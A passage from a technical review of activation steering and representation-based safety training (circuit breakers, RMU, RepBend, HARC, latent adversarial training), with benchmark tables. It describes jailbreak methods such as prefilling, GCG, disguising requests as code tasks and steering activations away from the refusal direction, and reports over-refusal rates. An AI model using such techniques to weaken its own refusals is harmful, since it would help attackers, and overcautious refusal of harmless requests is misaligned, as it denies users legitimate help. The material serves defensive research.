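| LoReFT | Learns an edit to a few directions in the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Changes all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a low-rank adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one steering vector that also detects the concept | 0.543 |
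| Difference of means | Adds the averaged direction | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a direction from a network trained to split activations into separate features | 0.165 |

The test favoured steering in one respect. The researchers used half the instructions to pick the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, but they gave prompting a single attempt. Prompting still scored higher, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its average rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

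Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the original weights alone. It also beat LoRA. The weak results therefore come mainly from directions computed by averaging, and learned edits to activations can compete with learned edits to weights. However, training does not guarantee a good result, since another vector trained on the standard token loss scored 0.026, the lowest of all.

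Difference of means was much better at detecting concepts than at making the model produce them. It distinguished passages that contained a concept from passages that did not with an average AUROC of 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. So a direction that reliably detects a concept may still be a poor way to control it.

With every method, increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept also began to fade from the answers once the vector became too strong.

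Later work improved steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains an intervention with a preference loss to add or suppress a concept. On Gemma models with up to 27 billion weights, RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. It also kept suppressing concepts under text attacks that defeated a prompt written to suppress them. For a developer who wants a model to stop doing something, that result may matter more than the AxBench score, which involves no attacker. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by using supervision to choose and label the features, so AxBench probably understated what those features can do.

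How well steering works also depends on how specific the request is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, defined targets at three levels. In one case the broad target is enthusiasm, the intermediate one is celebratory emphasis, and the exact one is the word "hooray". Their scores combine the same three qualities as AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaged over language features, personality and sentiment, the results for Gemma 2 9B were:

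| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

A steering vector made by averaging a few dozen examples set a general tone as well as a written instruction did, but it had almost no effect when the gowas an exact phrase. The vector pushes equally at every token, so it is poorly suited to making one word appear once, in the right place.

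In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte treat prompting as a form of steering and find that popular steering methods do not reproduce how it works. Their method, PSR, estimates a separate strength for each token from that token's activation, instead of steering every token with the same strength. PSR beat existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on imitating personas, but prompting did better on IFEval, which tests more complicated instructions.

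Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the side effects of such gains in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. Their benchmark, SteerScope, covers 23 methods and measures the intended effect along with general knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and truthfulness. On both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, no activation method produced a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. On the larger model, the version of PSR that acts on all layers raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered eleven normalised measures by an average of 0.12. That average weights every measure equally, so a developer who cares about only some of them could reach a different conclusion. Steering can also produce stronger effects than the prompt did, which is useful if a strong effect is worth the damage.

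The researchers built their vectors from English data and tested them on English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The figures below are for Gemma 2 2B. Each is a change on a scale from 0 to 2, with English first and the average of the other languages second.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
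| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Steering with difference-of-means vectors produced the concept equally well in the new languages, but the damage to the text more than doubled. A developer who checked only for the concept would miss the added damage.

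These benchmarks mostly test how well steering adds harmless concepts to the output of small models, several of them from 2024. They are good evidence of how steering methods rank against each other, but weaker evidence of how well steering would suppress dangerous behaviour in a current frontier model.

### Directions that carry more than one concept

SteerScope also suggests that side effects occur because the steering vectors contain parts of other concepts. Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. General damage from disturbing the network would not depend on the vector's sign.

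Siu and colleagues measured this overlap. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, targeting refusal, hallucination or bias, and then measured every other behaviour in their benchmark. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable and got worse by up to 76%. Some of the experiments deliberately weakened refusal, so not all of the harm came from steering intended to improve the model. But attempts to reduce hallucination also unexpectedly shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

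The researchers suggest that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. They did not test this hypothesis.

Conditional steering is a partial remedy that applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble a stored pattern. For refusal and hallucination, it caused fewer side effects than unrestricted steering and was similarly or more effective. It did worse for bias, where the condition triggered at the wrong times because the test questions resembled the ordinary prompts used for calibration.

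### Jailbreaks unlike the training data

The main argument for acting on activations is that it should also stop unfamiliar jailbreaks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained two kinds of intervention on 10,000 harmful requests with refusals and 60,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. One of them, LoFiT, adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. The other, ReFT, edits the activation itself:

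$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out a few directions, and the rest of the formula replaces the activation's values along them with new ones computed from $h$.

Both interventions worked on plainly worded harmful requests and failed on six types of jailbreak that were not in the training data. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each training answer so that the model reasons about the request, names the concepts involved and checks whether any are unsafe before refusing or helping. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

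| Intervention | Training answers | Direct requests | Six jailbreaks, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReFT | Ordinary | 6.0 | 44.3 |
| ReFT | With reasoning | 0.7 | 22.4 |
| LoFiT | Ordinary | 2.5 | 44.9 |
| LoFiT | With reasoning | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Conditional steering | None | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| Affine concept editing | None | 3.2 | 9.3 |

Affine concept editing, which shifts activations along a fixed direction, looks good in the table only because the table omits usefulness. It cut average accuracy on mathematics and programming to 7.3%, compared with about 44% for the other methods. Reasoning data caused no such drop. With LoFiT, average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 44.3%. On Qwen, attack success fell, and so did over-refusal, from 32.8% to 21.2%.

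The reasoning has to be about the particular request. When the researchers replaced the named concepts with one generic phrase about ethical guidelines, every type of jailbreak succeeded more often.

ReFT and LoFiT change activations but are trained on output tokens, so this result does not show that activation losses fail. Representation rerouting, which does use an activation loss, averaged 7.8% on the same jailbreaks without any reasoning data, although it tended to respond to them with nonsense. Adding reasoning data improved this only slightly, to 7.0%. The main comparisons always combine reasoning data with an intervention on activations, so they don't show how well ordinary fine-tuning on that data would have done alone.

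Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the failures: any transformation that removes all information about harmfulness distorts the activations at least as much as replacing them all with their average. This is too strong as stated. Suppose one number in an activation records whether the request is harmful and a second is unrelated to it. Replacing the first with its average removes the information about harmfulness and leaves the second intact. In real activations, it may well be impossible to separate harmfulness from other information this cleanly, but the evidence for that comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

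### Safety lost by accident

Refusal depends heavily on a few directions in activation space, so someone with access to a model's activations can weaken it. A developer who steers for an unrelated purpose can also weaken refusal without noticing.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model refuses whenever the second number is above 3, so the refusal direction is $r = (0, 1)$. The model refuses a harmful request at (1, 6). Adding the cheerfulness vector (3, −4) moves the request to (4, 2), where the model complies. The cosine similarity between this vector and the refusal direction, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, is −0.8. Subtracting the part of the vector that lies along $r$ leaves (3, 0). The adjusted vector moves the request to (4, 6), where the model still refuses.

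Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They steered towards traits such as openness and self-awareness and measured responses to 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points. In one exception, steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

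A vector's angle to the refusal direction predicted its effect well, whereas its purpose was a poor predictor. Under one of the jailbreak templates, the correlation between cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Over-refusal moved the other way, with the model declining more harmless requests when the vector aligned with the refusal direction and fewer when the vector opposed it. Computing the cosine similarity is therefore a useful first check on a new vector, and it takes little compute.

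Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied two vectors that a company might plausibly deploy. The attackers in their tests could send text but could not control the steering. The first vector, built from 100 harmless instructions, made models more compliant. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0%, but raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%, even without a jailbreak. The harm far outweighed the benefit, but it was predictable, because the researchers made the vector by reversing a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers.

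The second vector's effect is more surprising because the vector only encouraged answers in JSON, a structured data format. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the rate of harmful answers to direct requests from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak's success rate rose from 77% on the original model to 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Steering changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens of the answer, where JSON requires a bracket and so prevents the model from opening with an apology. This fits the shallow-alignment hypothesis.

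Subtracting the refusal direction works less well in real models than in two dimensions. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. Refusal may involve further directions, or later layers may rebuild the part that was missing. Li and Kasneci therefore train a unit vector $\hat{r}$ to find what to remove:

$$v^{*} = v - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} v$$

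The training loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful requests, and falls as the steered model gives more probability to words typical of a refusal. The vector must also satisfy two constraints. On prompts about the steered trait, it must produce outputs close to those of the original vector, and on harmless prompts it must not make refusals more likely. The program increases a constraint's weight while the vector violates it and reduces the weight once the vector satisfies it.

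They chose three traits because models respond to them reliably, then tested vectors for those traits against several jailbreaks, including three types not used in training. The figures are mean attack success rates in percent, with the worst case in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
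| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The learned correction brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama close to its own, with little loss of the steering effect. For Llama, the uncorrected vector raised the mean by 11 points but the worst case by more than 46, so much of its danger is not visible in the averages. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating adversarial tests on the steered model whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

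## Circuit breakers: training harmful activations off course

A steering vector changes a model's behavior only while someone applies it. A developer can build the change into the weights by training the model with a loss on its activations. The best-known method of this kind, the circuit breaker, developed from unlearning, which is meant to remove a body of knowledge from a trained model.

### Unlearning with a random target

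Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). They also wrote WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. RMU needs a forget set of hazardous text as well as a retain set. Before training, the developer draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it for the whole run. If $h^{\text{old}}$ is a token's activation in the original model and $h^{\text{new}}$ its activation in the model under training, at the same layer, the two losses are

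$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h^{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

The program averages the forget loss over hazardous tokens and the retain loss over harmless ones, then adds the two averages, with a weight on the retain loss. The researchers used the constant $c$ to make the target long because they had found that later layers process unusually large activations poorly. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

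On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which didn't show where hazardous knowledge ends. Retain sets on the neighbouring subjects worked less well because they retaught the model some of the hazardous material. Li and colleagues suspected that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

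### Harmful answers without their requests

Zou and colleagues adapted this idea to stop harmful answers of any kind. Their method, representation rerouting, also uses two sets of text. A language model without safety training wrote the circuit-breaker set, which contains short harmful requests and answers in many categories. The researchers discarded any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, which they would use for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

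Llama-3 needed two adjustments because it already had effective refusal training. A plain harmful request puts such a model into a refusing state, so its activations on the harmful answer that follows may differ from those during a successful jailbreak. The researchers therefore removed the requests from part of the circuit-breaker set and kept the answers. Without a request to trigger refusal, training can act on the activations that occur when refusal has failed. The researchers also added refusals to the retain set so that rerouting would not erase the model's ability to refuse.

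Including answers without requests lowered the average attack success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

### The rerouting loss, step by step

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch from each set.
2. Run both batches through the frozen original model and through a copy with LoRA adapters, and record the activations at the chosen layers.
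3. Compute a rerouting loss on the harmful text and a retain loss on the harmless text.
4. Add the two losses with the current weights and update the adapters.

The losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0, \cos(h^{\text{old}}, h^{\text{new}})\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h^{\text{old}} - h^{\text{new}} \rVert$$

The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is called ReLU. With two-number activations and an original value of (3, 4), the formulas give:

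| Trained activation | Cosine | Rerouting loss | Distance from original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

For (4, 3), the cosine with (3, 4) is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. For (−4, 3), the two products cancel and the loss is zero. Because of the ReLU, pushing the activation beyond a right angle doesn't lower the loss further. An activation pointing the opposite way would still hold the same information with its sign reversed, so there is little reason to reward it.

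The retain loss uses distance because a cosine loss would not penalize a change in an activation's length. For example, doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the cosine between them at 1, but the distance between them is 5.

At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for Llama-3, so the weights on rerouting and retention start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway, and end at 5 each. Having no weight on retention is less risky at the start, because the adapters initially do nothing and the harmless activations have not yet moved.

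The researchers applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. Training for 150 steps took 20 minutes on one A100 processor. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports using 500 steps for other models because they needed longer training.

Zou and colleagues also tried random targets. RMU's loss failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral it gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% versus 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench conversation score (7.1 versus 7.5). Drawing a new random vector at every step worked if all its entries were positive and failed if they were centred on zero. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) helps explain this. In a method related to RMU, one fixed random vector cut accuracy on WMDP from 54.4% to 26.5%, while a new vector at each step failed because successive updates pulled in conflicting directions. Positive vectors conflict less because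 they point in similar directions. Two vectors with many entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

### Results from June 2024

The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of the ten test conditions. The adversarially trained model is R2D2.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral with rerouting | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3 with rerouting |
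| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Later adaptive attacks overturned the main robustness result, but these figures still show where rerouting had an advantage over adversarial training. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and against translated requests. Rerouting did far better against prefilling, as expected of a method that trains on the body of harmful answers.

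In the altered-activations test, the attacker pushes the model's activations along a direction associated with refusal. This nearly always defeated the original Llama-3. A rerouted model has a second defence, because its activations go off course once it starts producing harmful text, even if it hasn't refused. The attack targeted refusal, though, and a more demanding test would be to search for a change that reverses the rerouting.

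The researchers also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, and the only attacks that succeeded were those that optimised the input embeddings (7.9%). It also scored higher than the original model on general benchmarks. Because Cygnet combines several methods, its results are weak evidence about rerouting alone.

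Rerouting also worked on a model that reads images. The researchers tested LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B on 133 harmful pairs of text and image. When an attacker used gradients to alter the images, the model complied with 91.0% of the requests before rerouting and 14.3% after. A written safety instruction reduced compliance from 77.4% to 12.0% when there was no attack, but under attack the model with that instruction complied with 96.2% of requests. Rerouting changed scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding by no more than half a point.

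The last tests were on software agents, which act by calling functions, such as one that sends an email. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions. Llama-3 complied with 58% of them, or 82% when the attacker forced it to begin with a function call. Rerouting cut these rates to 8% and 14%, and the score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0. For both the image and agent tests, the researchers had added training examples of the same type, so the results do not show that a circuit breaker trained on chat alone would protect an agent.

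### Probes that halt the answer

A developer can also monitor the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called harmfulness probes, on the same two sets of text. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network (an MLP). A probe reads the model's activation at each token of the answer. If it classifies any token as harmful, the system stops and shows a refusal message.

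With false alarms on ordinary conversations matched as closely as possible, the average attack success rates over five conditions were:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| MLP probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Rerouting | 11.2 | 3.1 |

Rerouting did better than the probe overall, but by less than one might expect given how little a probe changes. On Mistral, the MLP probe did better against handwritten jailbreaks and optimised input embeddings. A probe also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the user gets a readable refusal, but anyone who controls the software can switch the probe off. The attackers in this comparison did not know about the probe or optimise against it, so its figures probably overstate its robustness.

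The timing of the check seems to matter. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared activations on jailbreak prompts with activations over the first 32 tokens of the answers. One attack rewrites a request until it looks innocent. The harmfulness signal was suppressed on these prompts, but once the model began to answer, the signal resembled that of openly harmful answers. A probe on the answer could therefore catch a request that a probe on the prompt would miss. The signal stayed weaker even during the answer for an attack that hides the request in a programming task.

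### Kinds of harm

Rerouting generalises less well across kinds of harm than across attacks. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection on Llama-3 depended largely on how similar the tested category was to the training category. Protection transferred more evenly on Mistral. A developer therefore can't assume that training on cybercrime will protect against requests about weapons, and the amount of protection will vary by model.

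Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found more sharing between kinds of harm in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for individual weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even after the researchers had disabled refusal and prefilled the answer. They had excluded requests that belonged to both the training and the test category, such as malware that steals personal data, so overlapping examples are unlikely to explain the result.

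*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that reads images. A defence built from self-harm examples alone reduced attack success from 92.0% to 13.0% for violence and from 90.7% to 24.6% for financial harm. *EVA* (2026), which edits weights, also reports that a defence built from a single category transfers to others.

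These studies make it more plausible that models use some of the same machinery for different harms, but none of them used the rerouting loss. Rerouting may miss this shared machinery when it is trained on a narrow set of examples. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) likewise argues that the results of circuit breakers depend largely on their data sets. For now, it is safer to include every category of harm that matters, and to train a second version with one category left out to see how far the protection extends.

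### Representation Bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the cosine with distances. Let $v_s$ be the change in the activations on safe text, $v_u$ the change on harmful text, and $C_u$ the average cosine similarity between the new activations for different harmful requests. Representation Bending (RepBend) minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert - \alpha \lVert v_u \rVert - \beta\, C_u + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}$$

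The first term keeps safe activations close to their original values, and the second pushes harmful ones away from theirs. The third makes the activations for harmful requests resemble each other, which should produce one consistent refusal instead of varied nonsense. The KL term keeps the output probabilities on safe text close to the original model's.

The second term has no lower limit. If the original activation is (3, 4) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, moving it to (−4, 3) contributes about −3.5 to the loss, and moving it to (−400, 300) contributes about −250. The rerouting loss is zero in both cases. Training with RepBend therefore has to stop at the right moment, and Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to the weights on its loss terms.

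The training data contained 10,000 samples from each of three collections, covering conversations, harmful requests and jailbreak prompts. The baselines included RMU, rerouting and negative preference optimization (NPO), a token-level method that makes harmful answers less likely. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The "deeper access" columns cover GCG, prefilling and optimised input embeddings. The last column gives the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that Llama-3 still answered.

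| Method | Mistral, prompts only | Mistral, deeper access | Llama-3, prompts only | Llama-3, deeper access | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 46.5 | 84.2 | 14.1 | 67.2 | 92.0 |
| NPO | 1.2 | 13.6 | 1.1 | 26.5 | 43.2 |
| RMU | 11.9 | 23.3 | 7.9 | 15.6 | 72.4 |
| Rerouting, released models | 11.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 52.4 |
| Rerouting, retrained | 13.9 | 28.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 | 89.2 |
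| RepBend | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 89.2 |

Over all eight attacks, the average success rate against RepBend was 3.25% on Mistral and 3.13% on Llama-3. NPO, a token-level method, did better than RepBend against attacks that only write prompts, but much worse against attackers who had access to gradients or could write the start of the answer. On Llama-3, NPO also refused over half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. SCAV, a stronger attack on the embeddings, obtained harmful answers from the RepBend models on 39.1% of HarmBench requests for Llama-3 and 23.8% for Mistral, so RepBend's low averages depend on which attacks are included.

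### Losses with a destination

Rerouting specifies where harmful activations should no longer be, but not where they should go. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that its loss neither gathers harmful activations together nor separates them from harmless ones. RepBend does the first but not the second. Their triplet loss does both, and they show that the other two losses are special cases of it. Its harmful part is

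$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(h^{\text{new}}, p) - d(h^{\text{new}}, h^{\text{old}}) + m\bigr)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $p$ is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. The loss reaches zero once the activation is closer to $p$ than to its old value by a margin $m$, so it doesn't reward endless movement. A matching term for harmless text keeps activations near their old values and away from $p$. The researchers also trained a small module that disturbs activations to produce difficult harmful examples. The combination improved on earlier defences of this kind, cutting the success of embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B from 29% to 5%.

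HARC, which Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, gives harmful activations a more specific destination. It uses two directions, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. On a harmful prompt the loss is

$$L = \max(0, m - \cos(h_1, v_{\text{harm}})) + \max(0, m - \cos(h_2, v_{\text{refuse}}))$$

where $h_1$ is the activation at the end of the request and $h_2$ the activation just before the answer begins. Training thus raises both signals together. On harmless prompts it lowers any positive signal, and a second pair of directions does the same job within the answer. HARC adds a token loss on written refusals and a KL term on harmless text, so it is a hybrid of the two kinds of objective.

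The researchers retested older methods alongside it. The figures are average success rates over four prompt-only attacks and over-refusal on XSTest, in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B, over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
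| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| Rerouting | 12.0 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

HARC has the best balance here. Supervised fine-tuning is the fairest token-level comparison because it used the same data, but it lacked HARC's KL term, which may explain some of the difference in over-refusal. Rerouting helped Llama a lot and Qwen only a little. RepBend refused nearly everything, far more than in its developers' own tests. This is probably because settings found for one model do not suit another, which would fit the sensitivity its developers reported.

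The attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still worked 29% of the time against HARC on Llama and 34% on Qwen. The model's activations barely represented these requests as harmful, so the loss had little to amplify. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced this attack from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other three attacks to below 1%. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed around HARC, and given the history of circuit breakers, it seems wise to wait for such tests before relying on these numbers.

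### Signs of damage

A rerouted model often begins a harmful answer and then breaks into repeated or disconnected words. This may be acceptable for a nerve-agent recipe, but a user whose legitimate question triggered the rerouting would get the same nonsense. Yousefpour and colleagues saw garbled text on only 3 of 320 harmful requests with RepBend on Llama-3, and more often on Mistral, which had less prior safety training. Garbled answers can also distort the attack success rate. Simko and colleagues describe an attack that a judge model scored as highly successful against circuit breakers, although most of the answers were unusable stuttering.

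Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal in rerouted models by searching for refusal phrases and checking how improbable the text was, which helps to catch nonsense. On ordinary conversations, the failure rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3, compared with 10.6% for R2D2. In the RepBend comparison, the released Llama-3 circuit breaker failed almost half the time on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks.

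Multiple-choice exams can miss severe damage because the model doesn't have to write anything. In the HARC tests, RepBend barely changed Qwen's MMLU score, from 76.4% to 76.3%, but reduced its score for following instructions from 53.6% to 0.4%. Capability tests therefore have to include open-ended writing. Refusals of harmless questions are also worth checking. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful answers, their models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, a topic close to ones the models had learned to decline.

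Zou and colleagues also compared the activations of the original and rerouted models, layer by layer, on the opening of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards the cosine similarity dropped sharply, usually before the model had written a word of its own. The rerouted activation vectors often grew much longer too, although the loss had no term that encouraged this. When the researchers disguised a key word by changing its spelling, the rerouting on Mistral began only after the model had started to write.

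## Latent adversarial training: training under perturbed activations

Circuit breakers apply the loss to the activations, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) usually applies it to the output tokens. While the model trains, an optimiser perturbs its activations to make that loss harder to minimise.

### The objective, compared with training on inputs

Casper and colleagues set LAT beside ordinary adversarial training, which disturbs the input. Split the model into a lower part $f$, which turns the input $x$ into activations, and an upper part $g$, which turns the activations into an output. If $y$ is the desired answer and $L$ the training loss, the two objectives are

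$$\text{Inputs:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\bigr)$$

$$\text{Activations:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta$, with norm at most $\epsilon$, that increases the loss most. The outer minimization updates the weights $\theta$ in both parts of the model to lower the loss under that perturbation. The objectives differ only in where $\delta$ is applied.

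$x + \delta$ is undefined for text because tokens are discrete. R2D2 instead searches over strings of tokens. Embedding-space adversarial training adds $\delta$ to the token embeddings, so it is LAT at the lowest possible layer.

| | Text (R2D2) | Embeddings | Later activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the search changes | Tokens added to the prompt | The vector for each prompt token | The residual stream at one or more layers |
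| Limit on the change | Number of tokens | Length of the added vectors | Length of the added vectors |
| Passes through the model per search | About 2,570 | About 20 | 16 to 32 in two recent recipes |
| Can a real prompt produce the change? | Always | Rarely | Not always |

The last row shows both the appeal and the risk of the method. If a model withstood every perturbation up to a given size at some layer, it would also withstand any attack prompt that changed the activations at that layer by less than that amount. But a few gradient steps don't find every perturbation, and some of the training goes into activations that no prompt can cause.

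In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to resist perturbed embeddings also made it more resistant to text attacks. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 16 of 40 test requests (40%) against an R2D2 model and on 4 of 40 (10%) against a Zephyr model trained in embedding space. Training in embedding space took at least 299 times less compute than R2D2. In the one model they checked, the same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) mathematically analyses how resistance carries over from embeddings to text in a much simplified transformer. Some developers combine embedding and text attacks in training. *Information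 Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, which adds some text attacks with a similar running time.

### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

The search in the objective above looks only for perturbations that make the good answer less likely. This is untargeted LAT, and any failure satisfies it, including gibberish. Casper and colleagues used this version and measured the area under the trade-off curve between ordinary accuracy and robustness. For new attacks on images, LAT improved this area by 68% more than input training did. For text classification, its advantage over embedding-space training was about 1%.

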